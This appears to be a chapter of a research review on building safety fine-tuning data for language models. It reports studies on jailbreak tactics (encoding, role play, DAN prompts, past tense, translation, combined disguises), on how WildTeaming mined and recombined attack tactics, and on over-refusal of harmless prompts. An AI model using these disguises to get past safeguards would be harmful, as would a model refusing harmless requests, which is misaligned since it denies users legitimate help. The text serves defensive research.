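Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested diversity in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. Their dataset, Less Is Safer, has 2,400 examples, half harmful prompts and half harmless look-alikes. They chose the harmful prompts by looking at what happens inside a language model when it processes each one, rather than by using a list of categories.

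As a model reads, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. A single number rarely represents a recognisable concept, because the model spreads many concepts over the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer one and then reconstructs the original from it. It is trained to keep almost all entries in the longer list at zero, so each entry, or feature, tends to become active only for one kind of content. Li and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 130,000 features that takes its input from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. One of its features responds to biological weapons, another to legal questions about copyright, and others to punctuation.

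The researchers first had to find the features that matter for safety. They counted how often each feature was active in harmful prompts (a share *p* of them) and in ordinary instructions (a share *q*), and gave it the score

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)).

A feature with a positive score counted as safety-related. The logarithms in the score help it pick up rare harms. A feature active in 2% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones scores 3.0, while one active in 50% and 45% scores 0.2, even though the second has the larger difference in percentage points. The method also gives positive scores to some features that concern health statistics or academic job titles rather than safety.

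Next, the researchers built the dataset one prompt at a time, always taking the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. Suppose the ten-word flatmate question activates five safety features, and a 100-word story around the same question activates 20. The question scores 0.5 and the story 0.2, so the question goes in first. Its five features then no longer count as new, so another question about secretly reading messages scores close to zero. Dividing by length matters because long prompts activate more features just by being long.

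In a separate count, 1,200 prompts chosen this way covered 91.7% of the features that a language model judged to concern safety, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 random prompts.

To see whether coverage helps, Li and colleagues drew five sets of 1,200 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Core, a collection of 26,000 synthetic prompts, choosing each set in a different way. They trained the same model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training, separately on each set. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on two test collections, each with plain harmful questions and adversarial versions.

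| How the 1,200 were chosen | S-Eval, plain | SALAD-Bench, plain | S-Eval, adversarial | SALAD-Bench, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.0% | 3.5% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Fewest safety features | 6.8% | 2.3% | 26.4% | 21.8% |
| Representatives of clusters of similar prompts | 7.5% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| Most safety features | 9.3% | 4.4% | 16.9% | 11.8% |
| Most safety features per word | 6.4% | 2.2% | 17.3% | 10.0% |

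On adversarial prompts, both methods that look for the most safety features clearly beat the other three. But on plain questions, the per-word method did only slightly better than choosing the prompts with the *fewest* safety features, which itself beat a random selection. Plain questions are the better test of coverage across kinds of harm, and wide coverage made little difference on them, although Li and colleagues read the table as evidence that their method covers a wider range of risks. The benefit of wide coverage may come mostly from the attack tactics in the selected prompts.

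The advantage also depends on how the model is trained. The researchers chose gentle settings for this test, partly because such settings made differences between datasets easy to see. The main experiment used a learning rate ten times as high, so each step changed the model more. The next table gives averages over six tests with harmful prompts and five with harmless ones, again for Llama-3.1-8B. TRIDENT-Edge is the other version of TRIDENT and the source of the harmful prompts in Less Is Safer.

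| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less Is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Less Is Safer, harmful prompts only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

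Less Is Safer has the best combined score, because it causes fewer false refusals than the TRIDENT sets and fewer unsafe answers than WildJailbreak. Its false refusal rate is low because of the harmless prompts that make up half of the set. The second and third rows are the fairest test of the selection method, since they compare 2,400 selected harmful prompts with 2,400 random ones from the same collection. Their unsafe rates are nearly equal. Using all 19,000 prompts is hardly better than using either subset, so for this model and these tests, a few thousand TRIDENT prompts were enough, whether selected or random.

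Fine-tuning on the full WildJailbreak set, by contrast, leaves far fewer unsafe answers than fine-tuning on a small sample of it. The set also includes harmless prompts, so a random sample of 2,400 contains fewer harmful ones than the TRIDENT sample does. A developer can't assume that the number of examples that is enough in one collection will be enough in another.

### 700 examples against 40,000

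Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, cut a dataset even further by selecting for a specific weakness. They trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a reasoning model would refuse, based on its internal state at each token. The classifier was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

In poorly protected models, this estimate rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. The models had apparently detected the harm but complied anyway. Yin and colleagues call this drop a "refusal cliff", and they chose training examples by measuring it on each prompt. For 40,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, they subtracted the final estimate from the earlier high point, then trained on the 700 prompts with the largest difference.

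Yin and colleagues tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on plain and adversarial requests. The attack success rate was between 19% and 38% before the training, between 3% and 6% after training on the 700 examples, and between 1% and 2.5% after training on all 40,000. The smaller set, under 2% of the data, produced most of the improvement and lowered the models' scores on knowledge questions slightly less. The researchers call the results comparable, but the models trained on 700 examples gave two to six times as many harmful answers as those trained on the full set. The gap was largest on adversarial prompts, where the 7B model's rate was 6% with the smaller set and 1% with the full set.

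This result doesn't show that coverage is unnecessary, even though 700 examples spread evenly over the more than 120 categories in K2's list would come to only about six each. The models already recognised the harmful requests, and the training only had to repair the step from recognition to refusal. A model that doesn't recognise a kind of harm has no cliff to repair, so this method would pass over the prompts that could teach it most. The main comparison also lacks a random set of 700 and a count of the categories in the selected set, which leaves it unclear whether selection, variety or the models' earlier training produced the result.

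### Whether protection carries over

Small datasets could work if learning to refuse one kind of harm also taught a model to refuse others. A developer can test this directly by holding out one category at a time. With eight categories, the developer trains one model on all of them and eight more that each leave out a different one, adding examples from the remaining categories so that every model is trained on the same number. The developer then tests each of the eight on harmful requests from the category it was not trained on.

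Suppose a model answers 60% of fraud requests harmfully before safety fine-tuning, 5% after training on every category of harm, and 16% after training on every category except fraud. The other categories then account for 44 of the 55 points of improvement, or 80% of the protection. This comparison is valid only if the starting model had not already learned to refuse fraud and all the fraud examples were removed from the data. Removing STAR-1's "criminal behaviour" category could leave in a request for an email to steal banking details, because that request is classified under privacy.

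The selection experiments are at most indirect evidence that refusal carries over from one category of harm to another. Training on Li and colleagues' least varied prompts protected the model from plain harmful questions nearly as well as training on the most varied ones, as one would expect if refusal carried over. But prompts with few safety features can still come from every category, so the least varied set may have covered them all.

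A study of models that read both images and text supports the same conclusion. Adding even a blank image to a harmful question can make such a model answer it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, averaged a model's internal states over prompts it refused and over prompts it answered harmfully, and took the direction from the first average to the second. They then measured how far each image shifted the model's state along this direction.

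Wei and colleagues calculated the direction from one dataset, HADES. On a second dataset and under several kinds of attack, harmful answers still came with a larger push than refusals did, while harmless prompts showed almost none. Subtracting the push as the model ran made it safer. Different harmful requests thus seem to get past refusal in a similar way, which makes some transfer between categories plausible. But the researchers intervened in a finished model and did not vary its training data, so their results do not show that examples about fraud teach a model to protect the flatmate.

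Safety training on one kind of harm probably transfers least to kinds that are hard to recognize. Most models learn from ordinary text that stalking hurts people, but a question about growing a particular bacterium can look like homework, and whether to reproduce a song's lyrics depends more on a company's policy than on a general sense of harm. A developer would be unwise to leave a severe category nearly empty in the hope that examples from other categories will make up for it.

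### When someone fine-tunes the model again

Coverage can also affect how long protection lasts. Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the choice of safety data makes a difference.

The researchers started with Llama-2 models that had no safety training. Their safety examples were 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, paired with safe answers. For each later fine-tuning task, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of every safety example was to its representations of the task's examples. They trained separate models on the most similar, the least similar and a random selection of safety examples, fine-tuned each on the task, and tested it on harmful requests.

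With 5,000 safety examples, the 7B models started out equally safe, giving harmful answers about 7% of the time. After further training on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions, the rate rose to 44.7% for the model whose safety data was most similar to Alpaca, 41.3% for random safety data and 39.7% for the least similar. The order was the same after training on chat summarisation, at 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7%. Chance could explain any one of these gaps, but the least similar data did better than the most similar in 23 of 24 comparisons on the 7B model. The exception was a test with 100 deliberately harmful examples. The gaps were often larger on the 13B model, but there the least similar data had already produced a safer model before the later fine-tuning.

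Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could keep several models trained on different safety data and choose the one whose safety data is least similar to a customer's dataset. They also recommend keeping safety data confidential so that attackers can't imitate it. A developer who releases a model openly doesn't know what later users will train it on, and safety data that differs from the data for one task may resemble the data for another.

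The results do not justify deleting safety examples just because they resemble a later task. Without an added defence, the full set of 7,774 examples, including all the most similar ones, protected the 7B model better on all four later tasks than the 5,000 least similar examples did. After the Alpaca training, the rates were 32.3% for the full set and 39.7% for the smaller one (lower is better).

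## Covering the ways a harmful request can be made

A dataset can contain examples of every harm and still show each one in a single form. Suppose all its examples about spying are plain questions, like the one about the flatmate's messages. A model trained on them may refuse such questions but answer when someone asks in the past tense, in Slovenian or on behalf of a character in a story. If so, it has overfitted to a narrow threat model, in which people who want to misuse it say so openly.

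*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of Llama-2-7B, one trained only on general instructions and the other also trained on existing safety data. That data included "DAN" prompts, a family of role-play prompts that users had shared online. With the safety data, the rate of harmful answers to DAN prompts fell from 66.0% to 27.3%. On adversarial prompts with a much wider mix of tactics, it fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%, and on plain harmful requests it rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. The rise probably comes from the rest of the safety data, two sets of preference pairs in which the "chosen" answers are often harmful. The drop on DAN prompts may overstate the benefit of the safety data if some of the test prompts were also in the training data.

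### Why refusal generalises less widely than ability

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an explanation, which later work still builds on, for why safety training misses some forms of harmful request. A model is first trained on an enormous range of text, including dozens of languages, computer code and old novels. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly ordinary questions. The model therefore learns many abilities without learning to refuse harmful requests that use them, a problem the paper calls mismatched generalisation.

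One test used 32 harmful requests written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, mainly because it couldn't read the encoding. The more capable GPT-4 could read it and answered 11, compared with one when the requests weren't disguised.

Wei and colleagues also describe competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a user can add style instructions that make it hard to refuse. GPT-4 answered eight of the 32 requests when they came with such instructions and none when the researchers reversed the instructions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses this account to test whether tactics that fail individually can succeed when combined.

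The tactics in these studies fall into roughly four kinds:

| What the tactic changes | What happens to the flatmate question |
|---|---|
| The form of the text | It arrives misspelled, encoded or in another language |
| The story around it | It belongs to a novel, a historical account or a research project |
| The task | It sits inside a translation or programming exercise |
| The conditions on the answer | It comes with rules about tone, format or wording |

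Training against one of these kinds may do little about the others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and a popular role-play prompt that worked on 24 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 never worked with Claude. According to the paper's text, no role-play prompt worked with Claude, although the results table gives one of them a 9% success rate. Claude also refused a harmless request inside the role-play prompts, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse role play itself. Yet combinations of other tactics worked with Claude on up to 27 of the 32 requests. These success rates are from 2023 and don't describe current models, but any developer who trains against one tactic at a time can run into the same problem.

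### Collecting tactics from real conversations

To find more tactics to cover, Jiang and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They started with single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, gave the prompts to a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful response.

The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. For each prompt in the whole collection, GPT-4 then stated the disguised request plainly, matched the disguise to known tactics and described any new ones. This produced about 105,000 descriptions, or six per prompt. Software grouped similar descriptions into 5,688 clusters, some of them for unusual tactics such as presenting the harm as a joke or opening with a content warning. The number of clusters depends on how similar two descriptions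 must be to count as one tactic, so it isn't a count of fundamentally different ideas.

A language model then rewrites a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics. Two filters remove rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. The researchers call the whole procedure WildTeaming.

Many automatic attack methods find one disguise that works and then repeat it, which produces poor training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave each method 30 attempts per request, measured how often it found at least one, two, three, four and five clearly different successful attacks, and averaged the five rates into a variety score. A method that always finds one successful attack but never a second scores 20%. On the open model Vicuna-7B, an older method called AutoDAN scored 19.4% and WildTeaming scored 88.1%. On GPT-4, WildTeaming was hardly better than the PAIR method at finding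 a single attack (79.9% against 78.6%), but its variety score was higher (60.1% against 44.9%).

WildJailbreak, the training dataset from this work, has about 262,000 prompts with answers, in four groups: 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless look-alikes, 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts and 78,706 adversarial harmless ones. The harmless adversarial prompts use the same tactics as the harmful ones, so a model can't learn to treat an elaborate story as proof of bad intent.

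WildJailbreak is a synthetic dataset. GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts, GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral added jailbreak tactics to them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Only the tactics came from people's chats, which raise privacy questions. Each adversarial harmful prompt has the same refusal as the plain request it was made from, so a model is trained on one response to several versions of a request.

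### Training on plain requests, adversarial prompts or both

To find out what each group contributes, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 300,000 general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless adversarial prompts that the model refused.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | DAN prompts | WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts | Harmless adversarial prompts refused |
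|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial prompts | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial prompts, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Plain and adversarial prompts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Plain training data made the model very good at refusing plain requests, but it lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts by only 13.5 points, about a fifth of what the full mixture achieved. Adversarial data alone transferred better, producing about two-thirds of the possible improvement on plain requests. This is probably because a disguised request still contains the plain request, while plain examples contain nothing about disguises.

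In the table, the model trained with only harmful adversarial prompts has the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak's own test, at 1.0%. But it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts with similar disguises, and DAN prompts still worked on it 44.3% of the time. Adding harmless adversarial prompts to its training data reduced the DAN figure to 16.0%. This is likely because a model that sees only harmful prompts in disguise can learn to refuse WildJailbreak's style of disguise, which doesn't help with other styles. When harmless prompts share that style, the model has to identify the underlying request. The set with harmless prompts was presumably also twice as large, which may explain part of the improvement.

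WildJailbreak's adversarial test prompts come from the same process as its training prompts, so they mostly test whether a model has learned the tactics it was trained on. The DAN prompts come from another collection, and the full mixture's rate on them is about eight times as high. Even these may not be completely new to the model, since users paste popular prompts into chatbots and the researchers mined such conversations for tactics.

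The amount of data mattered as well. In a separate series with 150,000 general instructions, 2,000 safety examples helped a great deal, but the model needed up to 60,000 to respond suitably more than 95% of the time. Yin and colleagues needed only 700, but their models could already recognise harmful requests and this one was learning from scratch.

### TRIDENT and its three kinds of diversity

WildJailbreak's experiments often change several aspects of the training data at once. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate three kinds of diversity: wording, malicious intent and attack tactic.

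One of their eight measures of wording is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. "How can I read her messages" and "How can I read his messages" together contain 12 words, seven of them different, for a ratio of 0.58. For malicious intent, GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts into 100 categories, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i)

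p_i is the share of prompts in category *i*. Entropy is zero if every prompt is in one category and 6.64 if the prompts are spread evenly across the 100 categories. For tactics, the researchers counted how many prompts used each of ten common ones from the WildTeaming list.

The TRIDENT-Core dataset is built around invented people. An uncensored Llama model received one of 14 harm categories and wrote a scenario, then a persona with a job, a personality and a history. It then invented people connected to that persona, played each character and wrote a harmful request that character might make. A jealous tenant and a private detective might both want to read the messages of the tenant's flatmate, but they would word the request differently and have different plans for what they find. Llama Guard removed harmless prompts, and another filter removed near-copies. The final dataset has 26,311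 prompts, with safe answers by GPT-4o-mini.

TRIDENT-Edge adds attack tactics. The researchers rewrote each request in six ways: as a cipher, inside program code, in a less common language, in the past tense, in the style of a persona, and with ReNeLLM, a mixture of paraphrasing, restructuring and misspelling. They picked one version of each request at random and kept it if it got past Llama-3.1-8B. This left 18,773 prompts.

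TRIDENT-Core's entropy for intent was 6.21, equivalent to an even spread across 74 categories. The highest among six other datasets was 5.56, equivalent to about 47. TRIDENT-Core led on some measures of wording and trailed on others. Four of the ten tactics were more common in TRIDENT-Edge than in the WildJailbreak sample, and the other six were less common.

Wu and colleagues then reduced one kind of diversity at a time. They made two sets of prompts with less varied wording, one by having a model rewrite the requests in simpler language and the other by selecting prompts that resembled one another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from each set. The attack success rate, averaged over seven tests, fell from 27% before training to 19% with either of these sets and to 12% with ordinary TRIDENT-Core prompts. Similar prompts are likely to share intents as well as words, so the second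 set doesn't completely isolate the effect of wording.

For intent, they compared training on all 14 harm categories with training on only two, violent and non-violent crimes. The model trained on two categories also improved in the other 12, but less than the model trained on all 14. This is more direct evidence than the data-selection experiments gave that refusal partly carries over between harms, although "non-violent crimes" is a broad category that includes fraud, theft and drugs.

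The experiment on tactics used three versions of the same underlying requests. One model was trained on them only in the past tense, another only after ReNeLLM rewriting, and a third with the mixture of six tactics. The attack success rates in the table look low partly because Wu and colleagues counted only answers that a judge scored five out of five for harm.

| Training tactics | Past-tense requests | Persona requests | HarmBench | DAN | JailbreakV |
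|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 41% | 44% | 19% | 49% | 45% |
| Past tense | 12% | 49% | 8% | 30% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM | 20% | 36% | 7% | 26% | 24% |
| All six | 3% | 9% | 2% | 20% | 19% |

The past-tense model is close to a textbook case of overfitting. It learned to handle past-tense requests reasonably well, but its rate on persona requests rose slightly. The model trained on six tactics did better on both. However, those six included persona prompts, which were new only to the other two models. Its score on persona prompts therefore shows that training on a tactic helps, but doesn't show that variety protects against unfamiliar tactics.

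DAN and JailbreakV, two collections of adversarial prompts by other researchers, are a fairer test. The model trained on six tactics again did best, but by a smaller margin. On DAN, training on a single tactic lowered the rate by 19 to 23 points, and training on all six lowered it by 29.

Variety may not explain all of that remaining advantage either. The prompts for the six-tactic model had to get past Llama-3.1-8B before they entered the dataset, and the single-tactic prompts apparently did not, so the mixture was harder as well as more varied. That could also be why the six-tactic model beat the past-tense model on past-tense requests, where the specialist should have done better. Applying the same filter to all three sets would show whether variety accounts for the advantage.

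### Training a model to respond as it does to the plain request

WildJailbreak and TRIDENT teach refusal with answers written by another model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* describes a method that uses the model's own responses instead. If the model already refuses the plain flatmate question, developers can record that refusal, wrap the question in an adversarial prompt and train the model to respond to the wrapped version with the same refusal. The researchers made such pairs from harmful requests in HarmBench and kept only those where the model refused the plain request and answered the adversarial one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

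They also tried a second version that trains on the model's internal states instead of the words of an answer. The adversarial prompt and the plain one often end in the same words. For those words, training reduces the squared distance between the model's states on the adversarial prompt and its original states on the plain prompt.

The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmful requests come from ClearHarm and from WildGuard's test set, with attack tactics added or already present. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and from WildJailbreak's adversarial set.

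| Training | ClearHarm, attack success | WildGuard, attack success | XSTest, harmless refused | WildJailbreak, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Consistent answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Consistent internal states | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| Refusals from an older Gemini model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

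Training on consistent answers nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model then refused more than a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The researchers left harmless examples out of the training data to compare the methods on their own. They expect that adding some would help, and the results for WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts make that plausible. The false refusal figures are rough, because the two tests have only 86 and 105 prompts.

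Training on the model's own answers wasn't always an advantage. On the small model Gemma 3 4B, attack success on ClearHarm fell from 88.8% to 33.7% after training on its own refusals and to 3.9% after training on refusals from its predecessor. The stronger argument for consistency training is that if a developer changes how the model should respond to plain requests, the next round of training examples changes too, so nobody has to rewrite thousands of old refusals.

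Consistency training can't teach a model to refuse a category of harm that it doesn't already refuse, so it depends on good coverage of plain requests. It also treats the text added to a plain request as irrelevant, but that text often changes what the right answer is. For example, a novelist who wants a scene in which a tenant reads someone's messages doesn't need working instructions, so a good answer to her differs from a good answer to someone who only asks how to read the messages. The researchers warn that their models might learn to ignore too much.

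The tests include both tactics from the training data and new ones, but the results combine the two, so the fall to 2.9% doesn't measure how much the model learned about unfamiliar tactics.

### Refusal in other languages

Translating a harmful request is one of the easiest ways to disguise it, but most of the world's users write in languages other than English simply because those are the languages they speak. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a dataset called RefusEU to study how refusal transfers between 12 European languages. Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each language, covering 14 harm categories and ten styles, such as slang and role play. Each request has a refusal as its chosen answer and a harmful response as its rejected one.

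The researchers started with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. They used DPO to train each model on different selections of languages, then tested it on 1,400 harmful requests per language. The last column covers Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the researchers class as low-resource because less training text exists for them.

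| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B model, all 12 languages | 70B model, all 12 languages | 70B model, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Training on English data alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the 70B model still answered 13.5% of harmful requests in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovak rate to 0.7% and the Slovenian rate to 1.5%.

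The paper calls the balanced set of 12 languages the best for both models, but its results table supports this only for the larger one. For the 8B model, the balanced set had the highest average attack success rate of the four sets, and training on English alone gave a lower rate with a twelfth of the data. However, after English-only training, the 8B model often answered German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian users in the wrong language. A refusal in English counts as safe even if it is of little use to a user who can't read it.

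Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. English transferred best, with attack success rates between 0.4% and 6.2% across the 12 languages. After training only on Latvian, the model still answered 35.0% of the English requests and 33.0% of the Polish ones. The researchers conclude that transfer works better between related languages. The model trained on Polish did well in Czech (5.6%), and the one trained on Czech did well in Polish (3.9%). But Latvian and Lithuanian are also closely related, and training on Latvian left an 18.0% rate in Lithuanian, among the worst results for that language. The amount of pretraining text in each language may matter more than how closely the languages are related.

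Transfer could also be weaker in a model that is learning to refuse for the first time. These models had learned to refuse in several languages before other developers removed that behaviour, so retraining may have partly restored an old ability. The new training also used no harmless prompts, and the main test doesn't measure false refusals.

### Tests on unseen tactics and attackers who adapt

The evidence reasonably supports the claim that varied training data reduces overfitting, but not that it prevents it. Models trained on many tactics did better on outside collections such as DAN than models trained on one tactic or none, but they still gave harmful answers to 14% of DAN prompts in one study and 20% in the other. An "unseen" test is also often just one from a different dataset, so its tactics may closely resemble those in the training data.

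A better test would leave out one kind of tactic at a time, as a developer can do with harm categories. With TRIDENT's six tactics, that means training six models on five tactics each, with the same number of prompts and the same difficulty filter, and testing each model on the tactic left out of its training. The developer would also have to remove closely related prompts, since leaving out persona prompts removes little if role-play prompts remain.

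Even a model that passes all these tests may be easy to attack, because a test measures an average and an attacker needs only one success. In Wei and colleagues' study, nearly half of the 28 tactics never worked on Claude v1.3, and the average success rate across all 28 was about 17%. Yet an attacker who tried every tactic would have got an answer to each of the 32 harmful requests.

Persistence helps an attacker even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a model complies with 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attackers also learn from each refusal, change the wording and combine tactics, so their attempts get better. A fixed list of test prompts doesn't adapt in this way. Once the list is public, developers may also train on its tactics, and the score then improves faster than the model's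 resistance to other tactics.

WildJailbreak and TRIDENT teach models to respond to one prompt at a time, but an attacker can also spread the flatmate question over a long conversation in which no single message looks harmful. When a model can browse the web or read files, the disguised request can be in a document it opens. Training data for such a model needs to include whole conversations and records of tool use, with harmless versions of each.

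Developers can get a more realistic estimate by having skilled people and automated tools attack the finished model within a fixed limit on time and attempts, then reporting how many harmful requests succeeded and how many tries they took. They can add the successful attacks to the next round of training data, but should leave out some kinds of tactic so that they can still test the model on unfamiliar ones.

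## Repetitive refusals and the refusal of harmless requests

A dataset can pair thousands of very different prompts with nearly the same answer. In WildJailbreak, for example, every disguised version of a harmful request has the same refusal as the plain version. Varied prompts can't make up for the repeated answers, because training usually computes the loss on the answer alone.

If every harmful prompt has the same 12-token apology as its answer, the model soon memorises it and gives every token after the first a probability of about 0.99. Those eleven tokens together add about 0.11 to the loss, whatever the prompt, while the first token alone adds 0.69 if its probability is 0.5. The model then has almost nothing left to learn except when to start the apology, and it can learn that from any feature that separates the harmful prompts from the rest of the training data.

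The phrase "without her noticing" could be such a feature. A model that relies on it refuses the flatmate question, but also "How can I wrap my flatmate's present without her noticing?" *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such wording a refusal trigger, defined as what remains of a harmful training prompt after GPT-4o removes the openly harmful words. Harmless prompts that models refused were closer to these triggers in the models' internal states than those they answered. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the triggers caused the refusals.

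In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested how much a fixed refusal has to do with its prompt. They trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence about something unrelated, or a safe answer written for each prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also produced them for harmful prompts it hadn't seen. Learning a fixed refusal therefore looks much like learning to recite any other sentence when a prompt seems harmful.

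### Measuring how alike the answers are

TRIDENT calculates the entropy of intents from each category's share of the prompts. Token entropy uses the same formula, but with each token's share of all the tokens in the answers. The formula also works for whole openings. If 80% of refusals start with "I'm sorry", 10% with "I can't" and 10% with "Unfortunately", the entropy is 0.92 bits, close to the 1 bit for two equally common openings and well below the 3.32 bits for ten.

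The distinct n-gram rate is the number of different sequences of *n* tokens divided by the total number of such sequences. "I cannot help with that" and "I cannot help with this" together contain eight pairs of neighbouring words, five of them different, so the rate for pairs is 0.625. If 1,000 answers all read "I cannot help with that", the rate is 4 in 4,000, or 0.001.

Token entropy and the distinct n-gram rate can both be misleading. A dataset that only repeats one answer of 64 different words still has a token entropy of 6 bits. Its distinct n-gram rate would be low, but that rate also falls as a dataset grows, because common n-grams recur. A fair comparison needs samples with the same number of tokens, in the same languages.

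Counting how often responses begin with the same words is cruder but often more informative. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its responses began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of responses.

### Does more safety data cause more false refusals?

Liu and colleagues argue in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that repetitive answers cause false refusals. They took about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets and the same number from general instruction data. The figures below exclude the prompts.

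| Measure | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | Tülu 3, safety part | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, bits | 9.18 | 11.11 | 10.05 | 12.05 |
| Distinct two-token sequences | 4.8% | 15.2% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Distinct three-token sequences | 40.8% | 54.1% | 31.2% | 71.6% |

Safety answers are more repetitive in every row of the table, but the paper overstates the gap. The three safety datasets average about 10.1 bits and 10.1%. The paper's introduction instead gives averages of 9.2 bits and 4.8%, which are the values for WildJailbreak alone, the lowest of the three on both measures.

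The general data also had an advantage because some of it is in Spanish, as frequent three-token sequences such as "sin embargo," and "por ejemplo," show. A second language adds new tokens however repetitive the answers are. The apology is also less common than one might expect. "I'm sorry" occurs 3,643 times in the WildJailbreak answers, so if the count covers all 100,000, fewer than 4% contain it.

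The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data and tested it on XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Safety data in the mixture | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 63% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 82% | 85% | 97% |

The strangest result is the 63% for a model with no safety data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, a baseline without any added cue refused 5.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The models are different, but a gap this large needs an explanation, and Liu and colleagues don't offer one. The general data may have contained refusals, or the grading may have counted a small model's confused answers as refusals.

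The figures also fit poorly with another result in the paper. A version of the same model trained on the full Tülu 3 mixture, at least a tenth of which is safety data, scored 51% on XSTest, where higher is better. That model presumably refused about 49%, compared with 74% in the experiment with 10% safety data.

If the rates are comparable with one another, the first tenth of safety data raised the refusal rate the most, by 11 points. Between 30% and 80% safety data, the rate varied between 81% and 86%, which could be chance with 250 prompts. Every added safety example also replaced a general one, so the models trained on the most refusals were trained on the fewest helpful answers. The experiment also never varied the wording of the answers while keeping the share of safety data constant. It is decent evidence that adding refusals makes a model refuse more, but it doesn't isolate repetition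 as the cause.

### A loss with the wrong sign

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to change the loss and leave the data alone. They look at the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a model reads, adds to and passes on. Across many prompts these numbers vary more in some directions than in others. The researchers report that safety data concentrates the variation in a few directions, and they introduce an extra term, the variance concentration loss:

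L_VCL = −(variance in the top *k* directions) / (total variance)

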